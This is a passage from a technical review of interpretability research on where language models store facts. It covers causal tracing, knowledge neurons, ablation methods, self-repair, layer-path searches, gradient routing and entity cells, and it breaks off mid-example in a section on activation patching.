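An experimenter can also replace the subject with a similar one, such as the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum, instead of adding noise. Zhang and Nanda built 145 pairs of such prompts and restored MLP activations at the subject's last token in GPT-2 XL, five layers at a time. They found a clear peak around layer 16 when they used noise, but it hardly stood out when they replaced the subject. The peak was two to five times higher with noise across different numbers of restored layers. Meng and colleagues had reported that their results were robust to different noise settings, but that finding doesn't cover replacing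 the subject instead.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into states that didn't occur in training. Their evidence comes from a different task, in which GPT-2 Small completes a sentence like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". Certain attention heads copy the right name, and on clean sentences they directed 0.58 of their attention to it. When noise corrupted the second "John", they directed 0.26 of their attention to one name and 0.21 to the other, and restoring the heads that normally guide them didn't fix this. When another name replaced the second "John", the heads worked normally.

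This is a good reason to prefer replacement, and Zhang and Nanda recommend it wherever possible. They do not say that the noise results are illusory, and for some arithmetic problems in GPT-J, replacement gave the sharper peak. The two methods may also measure different things. Replacing the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum preserves everything they have in common, such as being a landmark in a European capital, so the trace finds only the parts of the model that distinguish them. Noise removes the shared information too, and some of the peak around layer 16 could come from recovering it.

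The measure matters because probability isn't proportional to the logits. With two candidate answers, raising the difference between their logits from −7 to −4 takes the probability of the correct one from 0.001 to 0.018, while the same increase from −1 to 2 takes it from 0.27 to 0.88. Probability therefore exaggerates the effect of a restoration that moves the difference past zero, where the two answers are equally likely. With replacement, Zhang and Nanda found that the total effect at the subject's last token was 4.33 times the effect at the middle subject tokens when they measured probability, but only 1.22 times when they measured the difference in logits. With noise, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the middle tokens mattered more when they measured the difference in logits. The special role of the last token thus depends partly on the choice of measure.

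Probability can also hide parts that suppress the answer. In the noised Space Needle run, "Seattle" has a probability of 0.001, so restoring such a part can lower the probability by at most 0.001, whereas a difference in logits has no lower limit.

Restoring one MLP layer usually has a small effect, so researchers restore several neighbouring layers together. Zhang and Nanda compared this with summing the effects of restoring each layer separately. For windows of three, five and ten layers, the peak effect of joint restoration was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sum, and the peak for single layers was fairly weak. The layers may do something together that none does alone, or a window of clean layers may block the corrupted information. Either way, the result applies to the whole window. Hase and colleagues' diagram of the Space Needle trace used windows of ten layers in a 28-layer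 model, which is a large location for one fact.

### The same method applied to grammar

Niu and colleagues tested Dai and colleagues' attribution method on grammatical agreement. They gave BERT sentences in which "this", "that", "these" or "those" has to agree with a noun, as in "Carl cures those horses", and used the same scores and the same kind of filter to look for knowledge neurons.

Niu and colleagues found neurons linked to grammatical agreement in BERT's upper layers. Their search returned one neuron, the plural neuron, for every pair of a noun with "these" or "those". It returned another for 93 per cent of the pairs with "this" and 75 per cent of those with "that". By the usual measures, grammatical agreement was about as localized as facts were, and in the same layers. Zeroing the plural neuron made most singular words more likely and plural words less likely, including "both"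 and "several", which had not been used in the search. It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which can grammatically go with a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", but occurs more often with plural ones. Niu and colleagues took this as a sign that the neuron tracks co-occurrence in the training text rather than the grammatical rule.

The edits also changed fewer answers than the shifts in probability would suggest. Zeroing the neurons for agreement reversed at most 5.2 per cent of BERT's choices between the right and the wrong word. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which editing knowledge neurons successfully changed the output in 1.66 to 47.86 per cent of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

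They conclude that MLP neurons hold "token expression patterns" and not knowledge. The experiment doesn't quite establish this, because a network could have some neurons for plurals and others for capitals, and a good method would find both. It does show that the method finds neurons that make a particular word more likely, whatever the reason. Dai and colleagues intended their filter to remove neurons that handle grammar, but a neuron that makes plurals more likely easily passes such a filter if every prompt calls for a plural. Similarly, every rewording of a question about Ireland's capital calls for the name of a city, so a neuron that makes city names more likely would pass.

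### Recurring neurons in GPT-2 Small

*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) makes the stronger claim that knowledge neurons route information and store no facts. Balogh studied the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small, which has 3,072 neurons, and had already identified 27 that seemed to control how the layer treats different kinds of token. For each of 20 factual prompts, he then used integrated gradients to find the layer's 20 highest-ranking neurons. On average, 7.3 of the 20 were among the 27. Eight neurons ranked in the top 20 for at least 16 of the prompts, whether the answer was "Paris", "Jupiter" or "Au". If the top neurons stored separate facts, they should have differed from prompt to prompt.

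Balogh then zeroed the 20 neurons for each prompt. The probability of the correct answer rose by 8.0 percentage points on average. It rose in 17 prompts, by up to 24.3 points, barely changed in two, and fell by 2.1 points in one. His explanation is that these neurons push the prediction towards common words like "the" and "in", so removing them lets through an answer that attention has already put in the residual stream. If he is right, they resemble neuron 3 in the toy layer, which is causally involved in the answer "Seattle" although the network does better without it.

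That result is hard to reconcile with the attribution formula. Zeroing a single neuron with a positive score lowers the probability of the answer, so zeroing a group of them should raise it only if the neurons interact strongly. Alternatively, the ranking may have used the score's absolute value. In that case it would have included neurons that Dai and colleagues' threshold excludes, and the experiment would be weaker evidence about knowledge neurons as they defined them.

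The evidence is also narrow. *Darkness Visible* is a single-author preprint about one layer of a model with 124 million parameters, and the result comes from 20 prompts. Dai and colleagues studied BERT, which reads text in both directions, and Balogh leaves open whether his account applies to BERT. He also concedes that his comparison with chance is too generous. Chance would put only 0.18 of the 27 neurons in a top 20, but attribution selects influential neurons, and he had chosen the 27 partly for properties that make neurons influential. He considers the recurrence of the same neurons across prompts the firmer result.

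The last layer may be a poor place to look for stored facts. Balogh found no comparable structure in the other eleven layers. *ACE* (2025), a study of editing for multi-step questions, reports that the final layers of Qwen3-8B seem to produce the output and store little knowledge. This reply defends Dai and colleagues' findings less well than Meng and colleagues', because Dai and colleagues found most of their neurons in BERT's top layers.

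### Controls for specificity

A defender of knowledge neurons can point out that the original results don't show Balogh's pattern. If the same few neurons had dominated every fact in BERT, facts with different relations would have shared far more than 0.09 neurons. The contrast between web passages with and without the object is also evidence that the neurons don't merely favour common words. A defender of causal tracing can cite the replications in newer models, some done with methods that don't use noise.

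These are reasonable replies, but they are indirect. A neuron that just misses the threshold for one fact can still affect it, so a small overlap between two lists doesn't show that zeroing one list leaves the other fact alone. The direct test is to zero the neurons selected for one fact and ask about others. For the Space Needle's city, four prompts would separate the main explanations. The table shows whether the probability of the correct answer should fall under each:

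| Prompt | Neurons hold the Space Needle's city | Neurons favour "Seattle" on any prompt | Neurons favour city names | Neurons help to recognize the Space Needle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City of the Space Needle | Falls | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| City of Pike Place Market (also Seattle) | No fall | Falls | Falls | No fall |
| City of the Colosseum | No fall | No fall | Falls | No fall |
| Architect of the Space Needle | No fall | No fall | No fall | Falls |

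The first prompt, which most experiments use, does not distinguish between the explanations. Real neurons may do several of these things at once, so the results would be a matter of degree.

Scores can provide a version of the same check that takes less work. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) considers whether neurons contain knowledge about cultures or merely signal that a question is about culture. A neuron that merely signals the topic should score highly on most of the questions. The scores were positive on only 29 per cent of them, which favours the view that the neurons contain cultural knowledge. Balogh's eight recurring neurons would fail this check.

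*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) shows that comparing selected neurons with random ones, as researchers often do, isn't enough. Yavuz gave Qwen3-0.6B, a small model, ten two-option questions about capitals and selected 12 neurons based on the effect of zeroing them. Zeroing all 12 reduced the model's preference for the correct option by 27 per cent, while zeroing 12 random neurons had no effect. Zeroing the selected neurons also reduced this preference on rewordings and on ten new questions, so by the usual standards he had found neurons for capitals.

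Yavuz then replaced the 12 activations with the values that the same neurons took on other capital questions, and the model's preference didn't change. The neurons had almost the same activations whatever the country. The model needed that constant signal to answer, but the signal contained nothing about Paris or Stockholm. In a second experiment, with two-step questions in a slightly larger Qwen model, substituting values from a different question did about as much damage as substituting zeros, so those activations did depend on the question.

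Yavuz's study is another single-author preprint on small models, but the control is easy to copy. Researchers could take the neurons that Dai and colleagues selected for Dublin and give them the activations they have when BERT completes "The capital of France is". If "Dublin" stayed as likely as before, the 29 per cent fall after zeroing would not be evidence that those neurons store the fact that Dublin is Ireland's capital.

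## Necessity: whether the fact is lost when the part is removed

A part L of a network is necessary for a fact if the model no longer gives the fact without it. To test this, researchers ablate L: they overwrite its activation with a value v₀ that should carry no information about the subject, and let the rest of the network run as usual. L is necessary for the fact (s, r, o) if, on prompts x that ask for it,

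argmax_w P(w | x, L ← v₀) ≠ o

A part is necessary for a fact if removing it changes the model's first choice from the correct answer, o, to something else. This is a stricter test than causal involvement. For example, the 29 per cent fall that Dai and colleagues measured in BERT can leave the correct answer in first place. Necessity is trivial for a large enough part, since a model without any MLP layers would lose nearly every fact.

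### Zero, mean and counterfactual ablation

The result depends on v₀, the value that replaces the part's activation. In zero ablation, v₀ is zero. In mean ablation, it is the part's average activation over a collection of prompts. In counterfactual ablation, it is the part's activation on a different prompt, such as one about the Colosseum. Researchers call this resample ablation when they draw the other prompts at random from a dataset.

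These can give opposite verdicts on the same part. Take a toy network that can answer "Seattle", "Rome" or "the". A general part adds 5 to the logit of every city name whenever the prompt asks where a landmark is. A specific part adds 3 to the landmark's own city, and the rest of the network adds 4 to "the". On the Space Needle prompt the logits are therefore 8, 5 and 4, and "Seattle" has a probability of 0.94. The table gives its probability after each kind of ablation, with the mean taken over equal numbers of landmarks in Seattle and Rome:

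| Part removed | Zero | Mean | Counterfactual (Colosseum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General part | 0.27 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Specific part | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.05 |

Zeroing the general part changes the model's top prediction to "the", so this part passes the necessity test even though it contains nothing about the Space Needle. The other two methods do not change the answer, because the general part does the same thing for every landmark. Yavuz's neurons for capitals behaved like the general part.

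Zero or mean ablation of the specific part leaves Seattle and Rome tied, as one would expect if the network had lost the city and nothing else. Counterfactual ablation puts Rome clearly ahead, because it replaces the evidence for Seattle with evidence for Rome. This can make a part look more necessary than it is. Suppose another part of the network adds a further 2 to Seattle's score. Seattle still leads Rome by 7 to 5 after zero ablation of the specific part, but trails by 7 to 8 after counterfactual ablation.

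A weakness of mean ablation is that the average depends on the prompts used to compute it. Over ordinary text, where the model rarely has to name a landmark's city, the general part's average output would be close to zero, so mean ablation would give roughly the same result as zero ablation.

Counterfactual ablation with a closely matched subject is usually the best of the three for questions about storage, because it preserves whatever the two prompts have in common. It helps to run zero ablation as well, in case the model's answer changed because the swapped-in activations supplied false evidence and not because the original ones were removed.

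### Two copies and a split fact

Even with a perfect ablation method, necessity would not be a test for storage. A network could have two parts, A and B, that each add 6 to the score for "Seattle" on the Space Needle prompt, while the rest of the network adds 2 to the score for "Rome". Each part holds a full copy of the fact, since either could supply it alone. Removing only one would leave the answer unchanged, so neither part is necessary.

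A second hypothetical network chooses between Seattle, Denver, Genoa and Milan. Part A adds 4 to the score of each American city if the landmark is in the United States, and part B adds 4 to the score of each port if the landmark is in a port. When both conditions are true, Seattle gets 8, Denver and Genoa get 4 each, and Milan gets 0.

| Removed | Probability of Seattle with two copies | Probability of Seattle with a split fact |
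|---|---|---|
| Nothing | over 0.999 | 0.96 |
| A | 0.98 | 0.49 |
| B | 0.98 | 0.49 |
| A and B | 0.12 | 0.25 |

When the network has two copies of the fact, neither part is necessary, though both store the fact. Someone who ablated the parts one at a time would see almost no effect and might conclude that the fact was somewhere else. When the fact is split between A and B, each part is necessary, because the network needs A to choose Seattle over Genoa and B to choose Seattle over Denver. Yet neither part holds the fact, since A would do the same for a landmark in Denver.

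Ablating A and B together reveals the two copies, but in a real model nobody knows in advance which parts to ablate together. BERT's 36,864 MLP neurons form about 679 million pairs, and a fact stored in three copies would remain after any two were removed.

### Necessary parts that do not contain the fact

The subject's embedding is the clearest example of a part that is necessary but need not hold the fact. It consists of the vectors that represent the subject's tokens before the first layer. When causal tracing corrupted these vectors for "Space Needle", GPT-J gave "Seattle" almost no probability. But "Space", "Need" and "le" each have the same vector in every sentence, including sentences about rockets and sewing, so the vectors don't identify the tower on their own.

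The embedding is an access point, a part that the model must pass through to reach the fact but that need not contain it. This isn't necessarily true of all embeddings. For a single-token subject such as "Paris", training could have put the country into the token's own vector.

### Self-repair

Both copies in the toy network are active in every run. A spare that becomes active only when the main part fails would be harder to find. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) reported this kind of behaviour in *The Hydra Effect*, in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model from Google DeepMind.

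The study used 1,209 CounterFact prompts and measured each layer's importance at the final position in two ways. A layer's direct effect is what its own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer, with every other layer held fixed. Its total effect is how much that logit changes when the experimenter replaces the layer's output and lets the later layers respond. The replacements came from 15 other prompts because the result varied a lot between replacements.

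For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since breaking a layer should also disrupt the layers that depend on it. When the researchers ablated attention layer 18 in one example, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer than it had before. They named this the Hydra effect. They also found a second kind of compensation, in which some late MLP layers that normally lower the leading answer's score lowered it less after an ablation.

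In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. At that rate, ablating a layer that adds 5 to the logit for "Seattle" would lower the logit by only 1.5, and a researcher who ranked layers by ablation alone would badly underrate that layer's contribution.

McGrath and colleagues give a small formula for complete self-repair. Let u be the input, let x be the main part, which normally equals u, and let the output be

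y = x + f(x, u), where f(x, u) = 0 if x = u, and f(x, u) = u otherwise

Setting x to zero leaves the output at u because f compensates, and so does removing f, because x is intact. Observing only the normal run would also miss f's role, because f contributes nothing there. The real effect was weaker because the compensation was only partial.

Nobody is sure why a network would learn to do this. This model was trained without dropout, an earlier explanation, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so encourages backups. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training may occasionally break components even without dropout, with a similar effect. Their ablations were at the final position, where attention collects the answer, so they are better evidence of backup routes for a fact than of backup copies in the weights.

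### Degenerate knowledge neurons

In *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023) looked for spare copies among neurons. They borrowed the term "degenerate" from biology, where it describes different structures that can do the same job. As in the two-copies example, a set of neurons is degenerate for a fact if suppressing some of them lowers the probability of the answer by no more than a small threshold, but suppressing all of them lowers it by more than a large one. The neurons may differ in what else they do, so deleting one that seems spare could damage another fact.

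A set of k neurons has 2ᵏ subsets, so the researchers tested only pairs of neurons that a gradient-based score had already linked to the fact. They reported degenerate pairs in BERT and GPT-2 as well as in multilingual versions of BERT and GPT, so the copies are not merely the same fact in different languages. They did not report how large the drops were.

*Cracking Factual Knowledge* (2024), a later paper by the same group (Chen, Cao and colleagues), casts doubt on the pairs. It tested them again in GPT-2 on a different set of facts. Suppressing one neuron of a pair raised the probability of the answer by 0.8 per cent, and suppressing both lowered it by only 0.9 per cent, so even the full pair was not necessary in that test.

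Their new method groups neurons that have strong connections to one another and allows groups of any size. Suppressing some of these groups lowered the answer's probability by 9.32 per cent on average, and suppressing all of them lowered it by 55.60 per cent. This gap is a much clearer sign of redundancy, but it depends heavily on the grouping method. When the researchers grouped neurons with k-means, a standard clustering method, suppressing some groups lowered the probability by 34.42 per cent and suppressing all of them lowered it by 38.86 per cent. The new method also discards any group that can't produce a high enough probability for the answer, so it partly selects for the pattern the researchers report.

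### The search for a minimal set of layers

The most detailed evidence of redundancy comes from Hochman and colleagues, who studied which whole layers have to process the subject. For each of two models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, they took 2,000 CounterFact prompts with one-token answers that the model gave correctly. One example is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the model should complete with "German".

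The first step was locking, which copies the subject's activations after some layer into all later layers, at the same token positions, so those layers can't change them. If the model still answers "German", the subject needed no further processing after that layer. The earliest layer that passes this test, layer 9 in the Merkel example, marks the end of the search.

A second operation, isolating, tests whether a few chosen layers are enough. It requires another prompt with a similar subject and a different answer, here Bill Gates and "English". Each chosen layer receives the Merkel vectors from the previous chosen layer. The layers in between receive the vectors from the Gates run, so anything they pass on to later words is about Gates. If the model still answers "German", it did not need the layers in between to process Merkel.

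Thirty-two layers have more than four billion subsets, too many to test, so Hochman and colleagues used a greedy search. Starting from Merkel's embedding, they jumped each time to the highest layer they could reach without losing the answer. Jumping to layer 5 produced "English", but jumping to layer 4 preserved the answer, and the next jump reached layer 8. The search stops when locking the last chosen layer gives the right answer. They call the result a minimal path.

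The average path had 5.91 steps in LLaMA and 7.97 in Qwen. One step is the embedding, so a typical fact needed about five layers in LLaMA and seven in Qwen. The paper's title describes retrieval as non-contiguous, which fits Qwen better than LLaMA, because 78.6 per cent of Qwen's paths skipped at least one layer, compared with 33.1 per cent of LLaMA's. In LLaMA, most facts used every layer up to the point where the path ended.

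When the researchers let the search continue past that point, it found a different path for 80.1 per cent of the prompts in LLaMA and 82.7 per cent in Qwen. These paths were longer, averaging 9.47 steps in LLaMA and 10.47 in Qwen, and ended much later, around layers 14 and 18 respectively. For about a third of the prompts, the researchers could join the beginning of one path to the end of the other and still get the answer.

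A layer is necessary for a fact only if every sufficient set of layers includes it. If layers 1, 4 and 8 are enough, and so are layers 4 and 12, then only layer 4 can be necessary. Finding one path therefore shows that the layers outside it are not necessary, at least for telling this subject from the other one. It doesn't show that the layers on the path are necessary, because another path might avoid them. Hochman and colleagues call every layer on a minimal path essential, but this means essential to that path.

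The model nearly always needs the subject's vector to carry the fact, even when several sets of layers can produce it. When the researchers let a path finish and then overwrote the subject's vector in all the later layers with one from the other prompt, the model lost the answer in more than 99 per cent of cases for the original paths and more than 94 per cent for the alternatives. The finished vector wasn't always enough, however. When the earlier layers were given the wrong subject, the model failed to produce the answer from the finished vector in 44.5 per cent of cases for LLaMA and 56.05 per cent for Qwen. This suggests that information from the subject's vector often reaches later words before the vector is finished.

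Hochman and colleagues note that a greedy search can miss paths, so their figures probably understate the redundancy. They also say the models may never use the alternative paths in normal operation. Those paths may be leftovers from training that work only when an experimenter forces them to. The location of the alternative paths also calls for some caution, because it changed when the researchers replaced the Gates vectors with a frozen copy of the latest Merkel vector. The length of the original paths hardly changed, but LLaMA's alternative paths ended at about layer 18 instead of layer 14.

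The experiment does not fully support their conclusion that facts are stored across several layers. They acknowledge that a layer on a path may instead extract the fact, prepare the subject's vector for extraction, or convert the result into a usable form. A path of five layers could contain one that stores Merkel's language and four that give access to it. For most of these facts, the results do show that no single layer can do all the necessary processing of the subject.

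### Putting information in a known place

In these experiments, nobody knew where the fact was, so the researchers could not check the location they proposed. In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) put new information into a small set of weights and then tested whether localization methods could find those weights. Their models ranged from GPT-2 to Pythia 6.9B. A companion test used sequences that a model had memorized during its original training. The location of these sequences is unknown, so the test measured only how much of a sequence the model forgot when the researchers removed the neurons a method had identified.

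*Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025), which reviews these benchmarks, reports that removing the identified neurons frequently affected the model's memory of other sequences too. The neurons contributed to memory of the target sequence but were not specific to it.

The injection test has a known right answer because the researchers changed only a few weights. Restoring the old values of those weights would certainly remove the new information. Zeroing the neurons is cruder, since it also removes whatever they did before the injection. A method that can find information confined to a few weights may not work on information learned in ordinary training, which updates all the weights at once and doesn't necessarily confine information to a few of them.

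Memorized sequences also differ from facts. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) argues that a memorized paragraph can't be reduced to one encoding at one point, because the model reproduces it with the help of many separate triggers in the text and its own general knowledge of language. Removing a single fact may therefore be easier than the side effects of removing a paragraph suggest.

### Models trained to keep knowledge in one place

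A more ambitious approach is to control, throughout training, where a fact is stored. In ordinary training, each example produces a gradient, which gives the direction to adjust every weight. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) blocked parts of the gradient so that chosen examples mainly updated chosen weights. All the weights still helped to compute the model's predictions.

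They first tried this on a 28-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories, a fifth of which mentioned forests, trees or woodland. They added extra neurons to the model, directed learning from selected words in those stories to the new neurons, and deleted these neurons after training. They then fine-tuned the model briefly on other stories, which repaired some of the general damage.

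One of their comparisons is a real case of two copies. The researchers trained one set of MLPs only on stories labelled as being about forests, and another set on everything else. When some forest stories had no label, the second set learned about forests from them, so deleting the forest MLPs did not make the model worse at forest stories. The forest MLPs were not necessary, even though the researchers knew exactly which part they had trained on forests.

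Gradient routing did better when only some of the forest stories were labelled. Deleting its extra neurons worsened predictions on forest stories more than retraining a model from scratch without the labelled stories did, though it also worsened predictions on other stories. Cloud and colleagues attribute this to what they call absorption, in which neurons that already respond to forests also help predict unlabelled forest stories, leaving less error for training to correct elsewhere. Absorption also makes the location's boundaries less clear. When the researchers directed learning about the word "California" to a single number in the residual stream, the words most closely aligned with that number after training included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

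If absorption is common, ordinary training may tend not to produce second copies of a fact. That would be hard to reconcile with the redundancy in LLaMA and Qwen, unless the alternative paths use the same stored information at different depths. Neither study tests this.

The most informative result for anyone who wants to interpret ablation comes from a larger model with 0.7 billion parameters. Cloud and colleagues directed learning on 20 words and word fragments related to virology to 80 neurons in each of the first eight MLP layers, and deleted those neurons after training. They measured the change in loss, which is lower when the model gives more probability to the words that actually follow. They measured it again after 32 steps of fine-tuning on general text and up to 20 steps of retraining on two virology examples:

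| Test text | Rise in loss right after deletion | Rise after fine-tuning and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Virology and related biology | 1.687 | 0.182 |
| The same, without the 20 words and fragments | 1.638 | 0.171 |
| General educational web text | 1.939 | 0.032 |

Right after the deletion, the model's performance had fallen more on general text than on virology text. An experimenter who stopped there would have concluded that the neurons were necessary for nearly everything and seen no special connection to virology. After the repair, the typical probability of the correct next token was about 17 per cent lower on virology text but only 3 per cent lower on general text. Much of the initial damage probably occurred because the rest of the network had learned to work with those neurons present.

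The remaining effect on virology is real but modest, and the method is sensitive to which words, neurons and blocking strengths the experimenter chooses. How cleanly a deletion works may also depend on the material. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) compares two kinds of material by training models on 100 stories repeated 128 times among 20,000 stories that appear once. In one version the repeated stories are ordinary text, and in the other they come with strings of random tokens. The test is whether deletion raises the loss on the repeated material without raising it on new stories. Random strings share little with the rest of the training text, so deleting them cleanly would not show that a fact about Seattle could be deleted as cleanly.

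Researchers could use the same procedure of deletion, repair and retesting on an ordinary model. After removing the neurons linked to the Space Needle's city, they could fine-tune the model briefly on text that never mentions the tower, then ask for the city again. If the model answered "Seattle", the removed neurons could not have held the only copy of the fact, even if they had first seemed necessary. If it did not, the neurons might have held the fact or given access to it, and questions about the tower's architect and height would help show which.

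## Sufficiency: whether the part alone can supply the fact

A part L is sufficient for a fact if the model gives the fact when L's contribution is supplied and the fact's other sources are removed. Each part passes this test in the network with two copies of the fact, but neither part does in the network where the fact is split between them.

The sufficiency test always involves the rest of the network, which has to decode what L supplies. The matrix W's output for the Space Needle, (1, 1), means Seattle only if later layers decode it that way. If they decoded the second number the opposite way, the network would output "Rome". A claim that a part is sufficient therefore has to specify the network around it.

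### Activations and weights

To test an activation, an experimenter takes a prompt x₀ that doesn't identify the subject, for example one with "X" in place of "the Space Needle", and sets L to the value v that it has on the real prompt. The activation is sufficient if

argmax_w P(w | x₀, L ← v) = o

Causal tracing is a test of this kind that uses noise instead of the "X". Some activations pass trivially. For example, the residual stream at the final position after the last layer always passes, because the model computes its answer from it alone.

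The only test that bears directly on storage in weights requires two models, one that has the fact and one that lacks it. The experimenter copies the weights at L from the first model into the second, then prompts the second model for the fact in the ordinary way.

The two tests can disagree. Suppose that an early neuron responds to the name "Space Needle" by adding a vector e to the residual stream, and that a later matrix turns e into a higher score for "Seattle". Injecting the neuron's usual activation at "X" produces "Seattle", so the neuron passes the activation test. The table shows whether copying weights into a model that never learned the tower's city would produce the answer:

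| Weights copied | Recipient already produces e for the tower | Recipient does not |
|---|---|---|
| Early neuron | No | No |
| Later matrix | Yes | No |
| Both | Yes | Yes |

Transplanting the neuron fails because the neuron contains nothing about Seattle. The matrix does contain information about Seattle, but copying it won't supply the fact to a model that doesn't produce e. A failed transplant is therefore weak evidence that the fact was stored elsewhere.

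### Entity cells

Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) report in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* that activating one neuron is often enough to make a model answer questions about a particular person or place. They call such neurons entity cells, after the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical brain cell that responds to one familiar person.

They took 200 popular entities from PopQA, a set of questions based on Wikidata, and wrote prompts that pair an entity with various attributes, such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". They recorded every MLP neuron's activation at the last token of the name. To make neurons comparable, they subtracted each neuron's average over 399 general prompts and divided by its standard deviation on those prompts. If z is the result, the neuron's stability score for the entity is

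S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z + ε)

where the mean and standard deviation are over the prompts about that entity, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A neuron with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4 scores about 25, while a steadier one with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1 scores about 36. The neuron with the highest score in the whole model became the candidate cell.

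Dai and colleagues had varied the wording of a single fact. Yona and colleagues instead asked about different attributes of the same entity, so a neuron that responded only to questions about Barack Obama's wife would have a large standard deviation and a low score. Their search can find neurons for entities, but its design makes it miss neurons for single facts.

In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, 99 per cent of the top cells were in layers 0 to 5. The two exceptions were the cells for "Power" and "Saw", titles that are also ordinary words.

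The researchers then suppressed each cell by multiplying its activation by a factor from 1 down to −3. At −3, a score for recall of facts about Obama fell from 1 to 0.123, while the score for Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 cells, 131 passed this test, meaning the model lost much of its recall of the cell's entity but still worked otherwise.

Yona and colleagues describe this as evidence of necessity, but flipping a neuron's sign does more than remove it. If one neuron adds 2 to the evidence that a text is about Obama and other neurons add 6, removing that neuron leaves 6 of the original 8, which may be enough. Multiplying its activation by −3 turns its 2 into −6 and brings the total to 0. The model may then lose facts it would have kept if the neuron had only been removed.

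The published list of cells also raises doubt about whether each cell is specific to one entity. Madrid has the same cell as the football club Atlético de Madrid, Japan the same as the Empire of Japan, and Troy the same as Helen of Troy. Each pair of names ends in the same word, and the method reads activations at that word, so some cells may respond to the word rather than the entity. However, most misspellings of "Barack Obama" led to one cell, "Paris" led to one cell in several scripts, and the short and long names of the FBI shared a cell. The main tests of such variants covered only these three entities.

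### Injecting a cell

For the sufficiency test, Yona and colleagues used the 131 cells that had passed the suppression test and asked two questions about each entity. Given the entity's name, the model ranked the start of a correct answer among its top five next tokens for 109 of the 262 questions. They kept those 109 and replaced the name with X, as in "Who is the spouse of X?" They then set the vector at X to an average over many entities and activated the cell.

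With the right cell, a correct answer reached the top five for 63.3 per cent of the questions. With a different entity's cell, the figure was 1.8 per cent, the same as with the average vector alone. Using several cells instead of one raised the number of entities that passed only from 41 to 42 of 79.

The contrast between the right and wrong cells is large, and it's hard to explain unless the right cell carries information about its entity. But the 63.3 per cent comes from a favourable selection of entities and questions, and it also depends on how strongly the researchers activated each cell. They set the neuron to

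m + α(v − m)

where m is its average over entities and v is its value for the entity in question. Setting α to 1 reproduces the value from an ordinary run. They tried nine settings from 1 to 200 and kept the best one for each entity, which they acknowledge makes the results optimistic. At 200, the neuron is 200 times as far from its average as the entity's name would put it. If the answer appears only at such a setting, the cell's normal contribution was not sufficient.

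The average vector also helps because it already represents something like a typical entity, so the cell only has to shift it towards a particular one.

Results in other models were weaker. The table gives the number of cells that passed the suppression test and the number of entities that then passed an injection test with up to five cells each. An entity passed if the answer had at least 30 per cent of its normal probability and a clear lead over both controls.

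| Model | Passed suppression, out of 200 | Then passed injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

Injection succeeded about as often in OLMo as in Qwen, but suppressing a cell in OLMo also reduced recall of the control entity. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B had the same top cell as the base model for 190 of the 200 entities. This shows that the cells survive further training, but it isn't an independent replication, because the two models share most of their training.

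### Whether an entity cell stores any facts

A neuron's value vector is fixed, so the Obama neuron adds a multiple of the same vector whether the question is about his wife, his birthplace or his party. That vector could contain all three answers in different directions, from which attention later extracts the relevant one. The neuron would then store many facts at once. Alternatively, the vector could merely identify Obama, and the neuron would be an access point for answers that later layers supply.

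The second account is more likely. It fits Meng and colleagues' finding that a clean early subject vector is of little use without the MLP layers above it, though that result comes from GPT and may not carry over to Qwen2.5. Yona and colleagues also describe their cells as access points to facts distributed elsewhere. In an exploratory test, they optimized a new vector to add at the cell's layer, trying to change the model's answer for Obama's wife without changing six other facts about him. Turning the cell up or down would have offered no obvious way to change only that fact.

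A direct test would be to inject Obama's cell at X while keeping the later MLP outputs at that position fixed at their values from a run without the injection. If "Michelle" still appeared, the cell's own output probably contained her name. If it did not, producing the name would have required the later MLPs to respond to the injection.

An access point may also store something. The name "FBI" and its expansion share a neuron, so that neuron's weights may be part of how the model stores the fact that the two names refer to the same agency. The same neuron could give access to the FBI's founding date without storing it.

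### Effects through a dormant pathway

An injection can also succeed through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can happen when an experimenter replaces an activation along a single direction. If d is a vector of length one, the patched activation is

h_B + (d · h_A − d · h_B) d

where h_A comes from the run that supplies the information and h_B from the run that receives it.

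Their example is a network with three hidden numbers, h₁, h₂ and h₃, and the output 2h₂ + h₃. An input x produces the hidden values (x, 0, x), so the output is x. Let 1 stand for Seattle and −1 for Rome:

| Run | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space Needle | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 (Seattle) |
| Colosseum | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 (Rome) |
| Colosseum, h₃ from the Space Needle | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 (Seattle) |
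| Colosseum, patched along an equal mix of h₁ and h₂ | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 (Seattle) |
| Colosseum, h₁ and h₂ both from the Space Needle | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 (Rome) |

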